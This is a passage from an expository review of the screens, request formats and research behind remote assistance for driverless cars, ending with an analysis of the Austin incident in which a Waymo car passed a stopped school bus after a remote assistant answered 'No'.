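One reason to overlay sensor data on the video is that the data needs much less bandwidth, so it may still arrive when the picture has become blurry. In *Assisting the Remote Assistant*, Schrank, Wendorff and Oehl (2024) showed 117 online participants short clips of city traffic at different resolutions, with or without an overlay of sensor data. Resolution affected how well participants understood the scene. The overlay's effect on what they perceived depended on the resolution, which fits the idea that the overlay helps when the video is poor.

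In *Improving road user perception in adverse weather*, Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people in a simulator to make a decision to help a car turn left. Overlaying sensor data on the video reduced collisions and improved awareness, particularly in fog.

*The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with 37 people. A driverless vehicle had stopped at a busy intersection where the traffic signal had failed. Participants watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and pressed a button when they thought there was a safe gap. In fog they could see only 25 meters, which oncoming cars covered in just over two seconds. Half of the trials had three-dimensional boxes around the relevant road users. The table shows the average results in fog.

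| Measure | Video only | Video with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Distance to the nearest oncoming car | 18.8 m | 26.3 m |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−14 to 46) | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| Self-rated mental workload (1 to 21) | 17.6 | 12.5 |

Across all weather conditions, participants took an average of 28.3 seconds to decide with the boxes and 23.5 seconds without them. Schrank and colleagues suggest that people with boxes waited until they were sure they had found everyone, or that the boxes themselves took effort to process. Plain video may demand more work from an assistant, but the assistant won't necessarily spend longer on it. Some participants seem to have decided quickly from a poor view.

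The reported averages imply a collision rate of about 0.1 in clear weather, with or without boxes. The boxes therefore helped mainly when people could not see the road users for themselves.

This may explain the less encouraging results of *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025). In this online study, 114 people saw seven situations in which a driverless car had stopped, with boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, solid colors over them, both or neither. The displays made no significant difference to participants' understanding of the system, situation awareness or trust. Questionnaire scores for complacency, meaning too little concern about supervising the car, differed slightly overall, but not significantly between any two displays. Participants only watched and answered questions, so the study could not show whether boxes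 would have improved their decisions.

Neither Brandt and colleagues nor Schrank and colleagues, in their 2026 study, tested boxes that were missing or wrong, so the benefits in fog were shown only for accurate boxes. Real fog also interferes with a car's sensors and obscures the picture an assistant would use to check the boxes. The assistant would therefore have the most reason to rely on the boxes when they were more likely to be wrong.

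Leaving out irrelevant road users can also confuse an assistant. The display in the 2025 experiment by Schrank and colleagues marked only road users relevant to the turn, to avoid clutter. Colley and colleagues marked everything relevant to driving because they assumed viewers would think the car had missed any object left unmarked. An assistant who saw no box around the courier could not tell whether the software had missed the courier or the display had left the courier out. A faint outline around objects that the car has detected but classified as irrelevant would remove this ambiguity without adding much clutter.

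### Reassuring passengers and supporting decisions

A display that makes people feel comfortable may do a poor job of showing whether the car is making a mistake. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested designs for passenger displays with 74 people over three days. In some groups, a program adjusted 16 features of the display, such as whether to show the planned path and how transparent to make it. After each version, participants rated their trust, sense of safety and mental effort, among other things, and the program used the ratings to choose the next version.

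Ratings improved in the groups that continued this process over several days, but Colley and colleagues warn that designing by subjective ratings has shortcomings. None of the goals was to help people notice errors. If passengers dislike seeing the color on a pedestrian flicker, their ratings could lead the program to remove the color, even though the flicker is a sign that the car is detecting the pedestrian unreliably.

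This may be acceptable for passengers. Someone who sees that the car has detected the pedestrian ahead may worry less and enjoy the ride more. But a reassuring picture could make passengers slower to ask the car to stop when something is wrong.

Before approving a path, a remote assistant needs to look for reasons to refuse it. For the delivery van, a helpful display would put live video of the gap next to the drawing, show which areas the sensors could not see, and mark possible objects near the path even if they scored below the usual cutoff. The shape behind the van door, which scored 0.3, would then appear as a question mark. This display would probably get lower trust ratings than a tidy drawing, and assistants might take longer to answer. A better test than trust ratings or speed would be to give assistants a mixture of safe and unsafe paths and count how many of each they approve.

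## What remote assistants have on their screens

Researchers designed the screens used in the experiments with boxes and fog. Companies have published much less about the screens their remote assistants use, and the fullest account comes from an inquiry mostly about other matters.

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked where these people work, whether they hold driver's licenses, how often cars request their help, and how the companies train them and protect the connection against hackers. He did not directly ask what an assistant sees. All seven companies replied, and on March 31 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published their letters with a report. Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate, and Carrier Management (2026) quoted him as saying he was working on legislation.

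Every company refused to say how often its assistants intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. In its letter, Waymo also withheld records of individual incidents, internal manuals and the limits of its system, calling them trade secrets. Nuro answered only in general terms, arguing that details could expose private information or weaken security.

The companies were defending themselves, so in their letters they stress how little depends on the assistants. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman calls it "really problematic" to imply that remote staff have no responsibility for safety. If an assistant's mistake can contribute to a car passing a school bus, as in Austin, it matters how well the assistant could see the bus.

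### What the companies disclose

The table combines the seven letters with a demonstration that Waymo published in 2024.

| Company | What the assistant can see or hear | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not described | Give the truck information or advice |
| May Mobility | Not described, apart from a live stream of data | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones outside the car's pre-approved behavior |
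| Motional | Exterior cameras and sensors, plus the car's proposed plan | Approve the plan or suggest another path |
| Nuro | Not described | Give "limited, structured input" |
| Tesla | Video, audio and vehicle data | Talk to riders, give advice, change the path, send set commands; drive slowly as a last resort |
| Waymo | Live exterior video with rewind, and a drawing of what the car has detected; other tools for other tasks | Answer questions, suggest paths, check the cabin |
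| Zoox | What the ADS sees and hears, and what it intends to do | Assess the scene or suggest a path |

Waymo gives each remote assistant access only to the tools that person has qualified to use. When a car sends a help request, software passes it to an available assistant who is certified for that kind of task. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Applicants must pass tests of color vision and spatial recognition, which suggests that some of the tools rely on color coding and three-dimensional views.

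The 2024 demonstration shows the tools for looking at the street but not how an assistant checks whether a cabin is clean, which presumably requires an interior camera. The rewind function could help with a question like the one in Austin, because a brief glimpse may not reveal whether a bus's lights are flashing.

Zoox calls its assistants tacticians. It is the only company to say in its letter that assistants can see what the ADS "sees, hears" and intends to do. A tactician might hear a siren before the ambulance comes into view, and could object to an intended maneuver before the car begins it. But "sees" could refer to the camera images, the drawing made from the world model, or both. Only the camera images would let a tactician check for objects the software had missed.

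According to a 2024 New York Times article quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*, a request about an unfamiliar construction zone appears on a Zoox technician's screen as a short message in a small colored window at the side. The technician then uses the mouse to draw a new route around the construction.

Motional's assistants see the car's proposed plan and the view from its exterior sensors. They can approve the plan or suggest a different one, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a crowded pickup area. They cannot see or hear the cabin, but staff at the company's command center track every car in real time and can monitor for problems with passengers, according to Motional. This gives passengers some privacy from the assistants, but an assistant may not know that someone in the car has fallen ill unless a colleague tells them.

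In 2022, about 90% of interactions handled by Motional's assistants involved unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, after the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. Motional does not say in its letter what the rest now involve. A screen designed mainly for judging whether a car can get around an obstacle would have suited most requests in 2022, but might suit few now.

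Tesla's assistants monitor a queue of help requests, and the company's software decides which car each assistant connects to. They cannot look in on a car whenever they like. Once connected, they can speak with riders, change the car's path or destination, move it a short distance forward or backward, lock or unlock the doors, and restart its systems.

Each command requires different information. An assistant would want to see the area close behind a car before nudging it backward, and to check for approaching cyclists before unlocking a door. Tesla does not say which camera views accompany which commands, or whether a car blocking an intersection is handled before one waiting in a parking lot. The software can disable some commands depending on the car's situation, which would leave the assistant with less to check.

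### What the letters leave out

None of the letters specifies how sharp the video is, how many cameras an assistant can watch at once, whether the drawing includes objects the software has identified with low confidence, or whether the relevant traffic law appears next to a question. Showing the law might have helped the assistant in Austin if the problem was not knowing the rule.

Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, looked at published demonstration videos from Cruise, Motional and Zoox. All three showed a drawing of the road and the detected objects beside several video feeds, and Motional also marked traffic lights on its map. This suggests that a Zoox tactician can compare the drawing with video, although Zoox's letter doesn't settle this. None of the companies showed a complete interface, which Wolf and Diermeyer suggest was probably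 for competitive reasons. The companies also chose which scenes to show, so the videos reveal little about how the screens look in fog or on a poor connection.

SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* lists information that a remote assistant might use. Interiano says that Aurora follows this guidance, and Waymo says that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that Waymo does too. Because the list only gives examples, following the guidance probably does not commit a company to showing any particular item.

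People can find out later what an assistant saw only if the company kept a record of it. May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts but does not keep the car's raw data after a session ends, so the screen recording may be the best evidence of what was visible. Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the software. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox say they log what their assistants do. Those logs would preserve an answer such as the "No" in Austin, but not necessarily the picture that prompted it.

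### Choosing what to display

Researchers have tried to work out what remote operators need and then design screens to meet those needs. Much of the early work concerned remote driving. Graf and Hussmann, for example, collected 80 requirements from people in the car industry and reduced them to 20 that they considered essential for safety.

To compare remote driving with remote assistance, Wolf and Diermeyer compiled 57 items from more than 60 existing interfaces, some for remote operation and some for use inside vehicles. Nine experts, each with at least a year's experience in remote operation, then rated how necessary it was to have each item permanently on the screen, with 0 meaning irrelevant, 1 nice to have and 2 necessary. Five experts, chosen at random, rated the items for remote driving, and the other four rated them for remote assistance. The table shows some of the average scores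 for the period when the operator is helping the car.

| Item on the screen | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Whether the person or the ADS has control | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| The car's predicted path | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Predicted positions of other road users | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Steering angle | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Outside sound on or off | 1.50 | 2.00 |
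| Highlighting of other road users | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Cabin sound on or off | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| The software's confidence score | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Sensor quality | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Tire pressure | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Items scored an average of 0.22 points higher for remote driving than for remote assistance. A remote driver needs much of the information a driver in the car has, such as the steering angle and the state of the turn signals. The experts considered maps, routes and trip information more important for assistance. This makes sense because an assistant typically decides where the car should go and leaves the steering to the ADS.

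Tire pressure scored low for both jobs, but the scores applied only to displaying it all the time. A warning could still appear when the pressure dropped.

Some of the other low scores are harder to accept. The experts rated highlighting of other road users below "nice to have" for assistance, but boxes around road users helped people avoid collisions in fog in the 2026 experiment by Schrank and colleagues. The experts may have been thinking of clear weather. They also rated confidence scores and sensor quality below 1, although both could warn an assistant not to trust the drawing. The ratings reflect what experienced people believe they need, and may underestimate information that matters only when something has gone wrong.

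The groups were also very small. With four raters, one person switching from "necessary" to "irrelevant" lowers an item's average by half a point. Wolf and Diermeyer suspect that the remote driving group included more people from passenger transport, which could explain its much higher score for cabin sound.

For remote assistance, the experts scored video 1.25 while the car was driving itself and 2.00 once it needed help. Many other items also scored higher when the car needed help, so Wolf and Diermeyer built two versions of a screen. The static version always showed all 29 items. The dynamic one showed fewer while the car drove itself and added the rest when the car asked for help.

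They tested both versions online with 36 people, whose average age was 26. Participants watched a car drive through an American neighborhood in a series of photographs, then guided it for part of the way by clicking on the road.

| Result | Static screen | Dynamic screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 76.7 seconds | 64.8 seconds |
| Clicks in the wrong place | 10 | 14 |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 68.5 | 76.6 |
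| Participants who preferred it | 4 | 11 |

The differences in time and usability were statistically significant, but every participant used the static screen first and then repeated the same task with the dynamic one. Practice alone could have made them faster, and it is a more likely explanation than the design because both screens showed the same items while participants were guiding the car. A third of the participants saw no difference between the versions, and another nine liked both.

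Participants also rated the items, and their ratings differed from the experts'. They gave outside sound 0.64 and network quality 0.92, while the experts gave both 1.50. The test had no sound and no live connection to a car, so participants had no occasion to miss either. Participants rated open doors higher than the experts did, at 1.50 compared with 1.00. Four participants complained that the screens contained too much information for the task. They were probably right about this task, but their complaint does not show which items a working assistant could do without.

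### A workstation with seven screens

The German Aerospace Center has published a much fuller layout than any robotaxi company has. Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl (2021), in *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, designed it for staff who would look after driverless shuttles from a public transport control center. They used videos of shuttles in traffic, interviews with control center staff and observations of their work to identify situations in which a shuttle might need help. From these situations they derived a list of requirements, then sketched a prototype on paper and made a clickable version.

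The workstation has three video screens in the top row, three information screens below them and a touchscreen built into the desk.

| Part of the workstation | What it shows | What it helps the operator decide |
|---|---|---|
| Three video screens | The view ahead, with other cameras available on the left and right | Whether the way is clear; what is blocking a door |
| Details screen: condition | The state of the steering, sensors, battery and brakes, with colored symbols for faults | Whether the problem is in the shuttle or on the street |
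| Details screen: position | The street name and the next five stops, with scheduled and expected times | Where to send an engineer; what delay to announce |
| Disturbances screen: lists | New problems, and those that staff are already handling | Which problem to take; whether a colleague already has it |
| Disturbances screen: call bar | The people the operator can call | Whom to ask or inform |
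| Disturbances screen: pop-up window | Suggested steps, a checklist and a "Give Clearance" button | Whether the shuttle may continue |
| Map screen | One shuttle or all of them, with optional layers for stops, planned paths and traffic | Where a shuttle is heading; whether traffic will delay it |
| Touchscreen | The shuttle's surroundings and original path, with forbidden areas in red | Where the shuttle should go instead |

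Three test scenarios show how an operator would use the screens together. In one, a fault limits how far a shuttle can turn its wheels. The operator learns about the fault from the disturbances screen, calls an engineer, tells the passengers what is happening and marks points on the touchscreen that lead to the nearest parking lot. The red areas rule out paths that would require too much steering. After completing the checklist, the operator gives clearance and the shuttle drives itself to the lot.

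In another scenario, a suitcase blocks a door from closing. The operator sees the suitcase on video and asks the passengers to move it. At Motional, the command center would probably handle this.

The remaining scenario is closest to the usual work of a robotaxi assistant. A sensor signals an obstacle, and the shuttle stops. The operator checks on the details screen that the sensor is working, then uses the video screens to check the shuttle's perception. Seeing no object, the operator allows the shuttle to continue.

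Thirteen men who worked in German public transport control centers tried the prototype by video call because of the pandemic. Kettwich and colleagues excluded one from the analysis because of irregularities in the session. The other 12 had at least four years' experience in this work, but with buses and trains that had drivers. They gave the system 5.5 out of 7 for usability and about 4 out of 5 for acceptance. Workload was low, between 3.5 and 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 21.

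Participants rated their own situation awareness at an average of only about 3 out of 5 in all three scenarios, the middle of the scale. The obstacle scenario produced the highest workload and the lowest ratings for how well the screens presented information and helped participants anticipate events. The prototype showed still images instead of live video, which may partly explain these results. A still image is weak evidence that a road is clear, because a person could step into view a moment later.

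Four participants wanted to know how many passengers were on board. Three asked for cameras they could move or zoom, and three wanted the list of problems to rank emergencies first, using color. Two wanted a sound when a new problem arrived. They disagreed about the number of screens. Four praised how the layout divided the information, while others wanted fewer monitors.

Schrank and colleagues later tested this layout in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*. Their 34 participants had the university or technical qualifications that German law requires for this work. They also rated it well for usability and acceptance. But as Wolf and Diermeyer point out, neither study tested which items operators needed, or when they needed them. To learn that, researchers would have to remove an item, such as the details screen, and see whether operators made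 more mistakes.

### Ten trucks on one set of screens

A Swedish experiment suggests that the best layout depends on the job. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (2023), Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues asked 15 employees of the truck maker Scania to look after ten simulated driverless trucks traveling between two depots. Most worked on automated vehicles or remote operation, but only one was a control room operator, at a testing facility. The participants' main task was to keep the trucks evenly spaced, and they also had to deal with problems along the way.

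One workstation had camera views, a map, a list of the trucks, and a diagram of the time between them. Most participants found the diagram more useful than the map because they were trying to control the time between trucks, and two trucks that look close together on a map can be several minutes apart if they are moving slowly. The experts in Wolf and Diermeyer's study gave the map 1.75 out of 2 for remote assistance, where an operator may need to find a way around a closed street.

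When a bathtub blocked part of the road, the truck sent the operator a request to cross the line at the edge of its lane. The screen showed the truck's planned route in blue next to the camera views. To decide, the operator needed a close look at the road beside the bathtub, and an overview of the fleet was of little help.

New alerts appeared in three places on the screen, with a sound. The one at the top had a red border but disappeared after a few seconds to avoid distracting busy operators. Several participants still missed alerts, so color and sound, which the German control center staff had asked for, may not be enough. Andersson and colleagues recommend requiring operators to confirm alerts and ranking alerts by their consequences for the whole operation, since a truck stuck at a depot entrance can soon hold up several others.

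For two of the problems, participants had to move to a second workstation with a steering wheel and pedals. The camera views remained on the first workstation, and participants hardly used them while driving. They complained about the narrow field of view, and one asked who would be responsible if the vehicle hit something the screen had not shown.

The trucks and the vehicles in the other layout tests were simulated, so a participant who overlooked something put nobody at risk. None of the tests involved experienced remote assistants helping real cars. The companies could use their own session records to compare screen designs in real use, but their letters to Markey contain no such comparisons.

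## How the car asks for help and how the answer is used

A driverless car that needs help may ask for a fact, for permission or for a route, and the ADS uses each kind of answer differently. Companies have described only parts of this exchange. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) describe all of it for an interface they designed at the University of Haifa to let people guide cars with short commands.

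### The steps of a help request

Suppose a fallen branch blocks a car's lane, and the only way around it crosses a solid line. With an interface like Tener and Lanir's, the request would go through seven steps:

1. Trigger: the ADS detects the branch and cannot find a way past it that obeys the traffic rules.
2. Choice of question: software identifies the reason for the stop and selects commands that suit it, such as "Bypass from Left".
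3. Assignment: the request joins a queue, and software matches it with an available person who has the right skills.
4. Display: the assistant sees the street with the obstacle marked, along with the speed limit and other local rules.
5. Answer: the assistant chooses "Bypass from Left", which also gives the car permission to cross the line.
6. Check: the ADS looks for a path around the branch that avoids other road users.
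7. Action or refusal: the car drives around the branch, or stays where it is if it finds no safe path.

A mistake in an early step is hard to correct later. The ADS sends a request only if it detects a problem, so a car that misreads a scene with high confidence will drive on without requesting help. If the ADS detects a problem but misidentifies it, it may offer the assistant the wrong choices. Tener and Lanir assume that the ADS can usually identify why it has stopped, but they also included a tab with every command for cases when it cannot.

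A car may need remote help for many reasons. For *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2023) interviewed 14 experts, with about 20 years' experience on average, about when cars would need it. Road obstacles came up 40 times, problems with roads and signals 35 times, and technical faults 32 times. Traffic rules and limits on where the car may drive came up only 11 times. These figures count mentions in interviews, so they may not reflect how often each problem occurs on the road. The mix of problems also changes as cars improve, as it did at Motional once its cars got better at avoiding obstacles.

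One of the experts who tried the 2025 design liked its display of traffic signs because an operator arrives "from nowhere". Tener and Lanir expect the assistant to keep watching after answering, until the car has dealt with the obstacle, so they are unsure how much time giving the car commands saves compared with driving it remotely.

### The forms an answer can take

Most answers take one of the forms in this table. The last column is an inference from how an ADS plans its path, because companies have not published the details of their checks.

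| Form of answer | What the assistant decides | What the ADS can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to a factual question | Whether something is true | Very little, if it asked because it could not tell |
| Classifying an object | What an object is, or whether the car can drive through the space | The object's size and movement |
| Approving a proposed plan | Whether the car may carry out its own plan | Whether the path is still clear |
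| Choosing between suggested paths | Which of several plans is best | Whether the chosen path is clear |
| Setting waypoints | A few points the car should pass through | Whether it can steer through them without hitting anything |
| Drawing a path | The whole line the car should follow | Whether it can follow the line without hitting anything |
| Giving a high-level command | The kind of maneuver, such as passing on the left | Whether it can find a safe way to do it |

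Sometimes the car only needs a fact from the human assistant. In an example from Tener and Lanir, the sensors detect a moving object ahead but cannot distinguish a falling rock from a plastic bag in the wind. Once the assistant identifies it as a bag, the ADS can plan the rest of the drive on its own. When the ADS has identified the objects around it but has no acceptable path, a fact may not help, and the assistant has to supply a route or permission to break a rule.

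Approving a plan takes one click, but it works only if the car has already found a good one. Waypoints and drawn paths are more useful when all of the car's plans are bad, though they give the assistant more chances to make mistakes.

### Choosing, clicking and drawing

Two laboratory studies have compared some of these forms by having the same people use each one. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide simulated cars through road works on a three-lane road. The participants were 18 to 28 years old and had no experience of remote operation, but played video games for an average of 13 hours a week.

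Each participant used three methods to guide the cars. With path planning, the software suggested up to three paths and the participant picked one. With the other two, the participant either placed waypoints with mouse clicks or drew the path by dragging the mouse. Between one and four cars asked for help at once, and the participant had two minutes to get all of them through. Each car had to travel 600 meters and already had a path for the first 200.

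| Average result | Choosing a suggested path | Setting waypoints | Drawing a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to 2, lower is better) | −1.20 | −0.52 | −0.01 |
| Fewest inputs needed per car without zooming out | 3 | 7 | 10 |

When participants chose a suggested path, the cars also stayed closer to the middle of their lanes and waited the least. Participants missed the most requests when drawing, and the gap between drawing and the other methods widened sharply when four cars needed help at once. Average workload across all three methods rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four.

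Low numbers on the study's satisfaction scale mean high satisfaction, so the abstract's report of lower satisfaction with suggested paths appears to be a misreading. The study's claim that people were more satisfied with two requests than with one has the same problem, since the reported scores show more satisfaction with one.

The results are good evidence that choosing a path is easier than drawing one, but weaker evidence that it is safer, because Colley and colleagues made sure at least one suggested path was always suitable. Participants never had to reject all the suggestions, which an assistant would have to do if every path passed too close to a person the car had not detected. The simulated cars kept their collision avoidance but did not check whether a path would get them out of the road works. Colley and colleagues recommend suggested paths as the default, with waypoints available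 when the suggestions are poor.

The other study, *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* by Nick, Käppler and Deml of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, included a method closer to the question in Austin. Eighteen people aged 19 to 35 watched six videos of real streets filmed on a rainy day, in which a car supposedly needed help. They handled each situation three times on a touchscreen, once by classifying the obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object", once by drawing a path with a pen, and once by tapping waypoints.

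| Average result | Classifying the obstacle | Drawing a path | Setting waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from accepting the request to answering | 28.1 seconds | 33.6 seconds | 36.3 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 21, lower is better) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| User experience (1 to 7, higher is better) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Classifying the obstacle produced a significantly lower workload than the other methods, but the differences in time were not significant. Participants still took 28 seconds to press one of three buttons. They probably spent most of that time working out what was going on, so a simpler form of answer cannot save much of it. The participants were beginners and got faster as they went along, partly because every round used the same six videos.

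Nick and colleagues recommend abandoning waypoints, which their participants liked least and often found unintuitive. In the ROADS study, however, people preferred waypoints to drawing. The equipment may explain the difference, since drawing a line is easier with a pen than with a mouse. Nick and colleagues' participants also drew one short path on a still picture, while those in the ROADS study had to keep extending a path for a moving car.

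Nick and colleagues did not report how many of the answers were correct. Classifying an obstacle felt easier than drawing a path around it, but an assistant can find the task easy and still press the wrong button. A bad path may be easier to notice than a bad classification, because the assistant can see on the screen where the path leads.

### Guiding a car with commands

Tener and Lanir tested their commands with 14 people, of whom 12 had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, many of them in an army. The other two had helped develop such systems. In video calls lasting about 90 minutes, participants clicked through a 175-screen prototype in which they dealt with police blocking a road, an obstacle in the lane and a junction with heavy traffic.

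All but one participant thought that guiding a car with commands was realistic and desirable. The average usability score was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), almost the same as the average for systems in 21 earlier studies. The prototype scored worse than those systems on information quality.

Some commands meant different things to different people. Five participants wanted a clearer version of "Progress Slowly", and one of them asked whether the car would creep forward and then stop, or move a fixed distance. One participant pointed out that a path drawn on a screen is fixed while the traffic keeps moving. At the busy junction, four participants would have preferred a steering wheel and pedals, and one estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten.

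Nobody in this study guided a moving car, so it could not show whether commands lead to good decisions. But it showed that the same short message can mean different things to an assistant and a car, which is also a risk with a one-word answer.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

On January 12, 2026, the car in Austin asked for a fact. The NTSB describes an undivided street with two through lanes in each direction and a 35 mph speed limit. It was a clear day and the road was dry. The school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane.

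The Waymo car, a Jaguar I-Pace, was heading east in the left through lane. It correctly stopped for the bus and asked the assistant in Novi about the signals. Three vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it, and another passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and so did the vehicle behind it.

The NTSB's account is still preliminary and gives no probable cause. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, since the investigators have established the order of events but not why the assistant answered "No" or how the ADS used the answer. They have not published the picture the assistant saw, how long the answer took or what other answers the assistant could have given. When the investigation opened in January,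 CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said it would likely take 12 to 14 months, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Other Waymo cars had passed school buses in Austin for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release that the company deployed widely in mid-September 2025. Cars would stop for a bus, wrongly classify themselves as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Waymo connected 12 citations to this fault. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

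By late January, Austin's school district had documented 23 incidents during the school year, including some after the recall, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). By then, Waymo was working with the district to test how buses' lights and stop arms look in different conditions, School Bus Fleet reported in March. These tests might help the ADS recognize active signals without asking for help.

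In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). It is unclear how many of the later incidents involved a remote assistant. If several did, Waymo may need to change the questions its cars send to remote assistants as well as its driving software.

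### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

To answer the question in Austin, the assistant only had to look at the bus and did not need to know Texas law or plan a route. The Karlsruhe results suggest that a task like this takes less effort than drawing a path. The simplicity of the task also makes the assistant's possible lack of a US license, which Markey's office raised, a less convincing explanation for what happened. Somebody who had never driven in Texas could still see a flashing light, though a person unfamiliar with American school buses might not know which lights count as "active signals".

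Judging by its wording, the question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it was some other kind of vehicle, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If there was no button for "I can't tell", it could also mean that the assistant saw no signals in a poor picture. The ADS might reasonably treat these cases differently, but a "No" would not distinguish between them.

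A narrow question also directs attention to one detail. An assistant looking for lights on the bus may not notice children at the curb or wonder why the car has stopped. A more open question, such as whether the car should wait, might have led the assistant to look at the whole street, but answering it would have taken longer and required more knowledge of the law. Other traffic could have misled the assistant in either case, because a line of cars driving past a bus makes it look as if nobody has to stop.

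The assistant may not have known what the car would do with the answer. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" sounds like a request to classify the bus, but "No" apparently led the car to drive past it. Tener and Lanir's participants wanted the screen to show the consequences of a command before they gave it. A similar preview in Austin could have shown that the car would pass the bus, with a prompt for the assistant to confirm that the stop arms were retracted.

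If the assistant wrongly says "Yes", the car waits longer than necessary, but a wrong "No" may lead the car to pass a bus while children are crossing the street. It would therefore make sense to require stronger evidence for "No" than for "Yes".

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the car's own evidence should matter. Suppose the ADS thinks there is a 90% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

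(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

After a "No", there would still be about a 32% chance that the car was about to pass a bus illegally. If the ADS had initially put the chance at 50%, a "No" would lower it to 5%. An ADS that just accepts the answer would treat both cases the same. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce the 32% to about 2%, provided the two people made mistakes independently. They might not if both were looking at the same unclear picture.

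### Checking a path and checking a fact

The companies gave Senator Edward J. Markey differently worded assurances about dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the assistant's information was out of date. Waymo wrote that its automated driving system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate". Markey's office doubts these assurances because of the Austin incident, and asked why the car followed the advice.

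The assurances are most believable when the assistant suggests a route. After the crash in Santa Monica eleven days later, a remote assistant gave the Waymo car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB. An ADS can check directions like these against its world model, stay stopped if a person or another car is in the way, and keep checking as it drives. But it cannot avoid an object it has not detected, such as the courier behind the van door in the earlier example.

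A factual answer is harder for the car to check. The car in Austin asked about the signals, presumably because its software could not identify them with enough confidence. If it could have reliably recognized a wrong answer, it would have had little reason to ask. Zoox's assurance has the same weakness, since an ADS can reject advice that conflicts with its surroundings only if it perceives them fairly accurately.

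A correction to Sims's *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* gives Waymo's position that remote staff only provide context for the ADS. That probably describes what happened in Austin accurately, but the context staff provided there seems to have determined whether the car waited.

Perhaps the ADS would have rejected advice that led directly to a collision. Waymo says in its recall report that the systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars passed school buses. If a child had stepped out on East Oltorf Street, the car might well have braked. So the companies' assurance may be mostly true of collisions but much less true of traffic laws. Markey's office does not make this distinction, but its criticism holds for the assurance as the companies worded it. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous even when the lane is clear,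 because a child could run out too late for any car to stop.

Tener and Lanir propose that a person should be able to overrule the ADS on a "logical constraint", such as a solid line that keeps a car stuck behind an animal or a shadow that the car has mistaken for an object, but not on a physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle. This rule works well for the fallen branch. In Austin, however, it might have produced the same result, because the lane ahead was apparently clear and only the bus's signals required the car to wait. Some traffic rules protect people who are not yet in the road, and an ADS should give those rules more weight than it gives a solid line.

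The ADS could at least partly check a fact by looking for other evidence, such as the vehicle's color and shape or children waiting nearby. Koopman notes that Waymo could have used online tracking apps to avoid school buses. The location data from these apps could also help confirm that a stopped vehicle is a school bus, though not that its lights are flashing.

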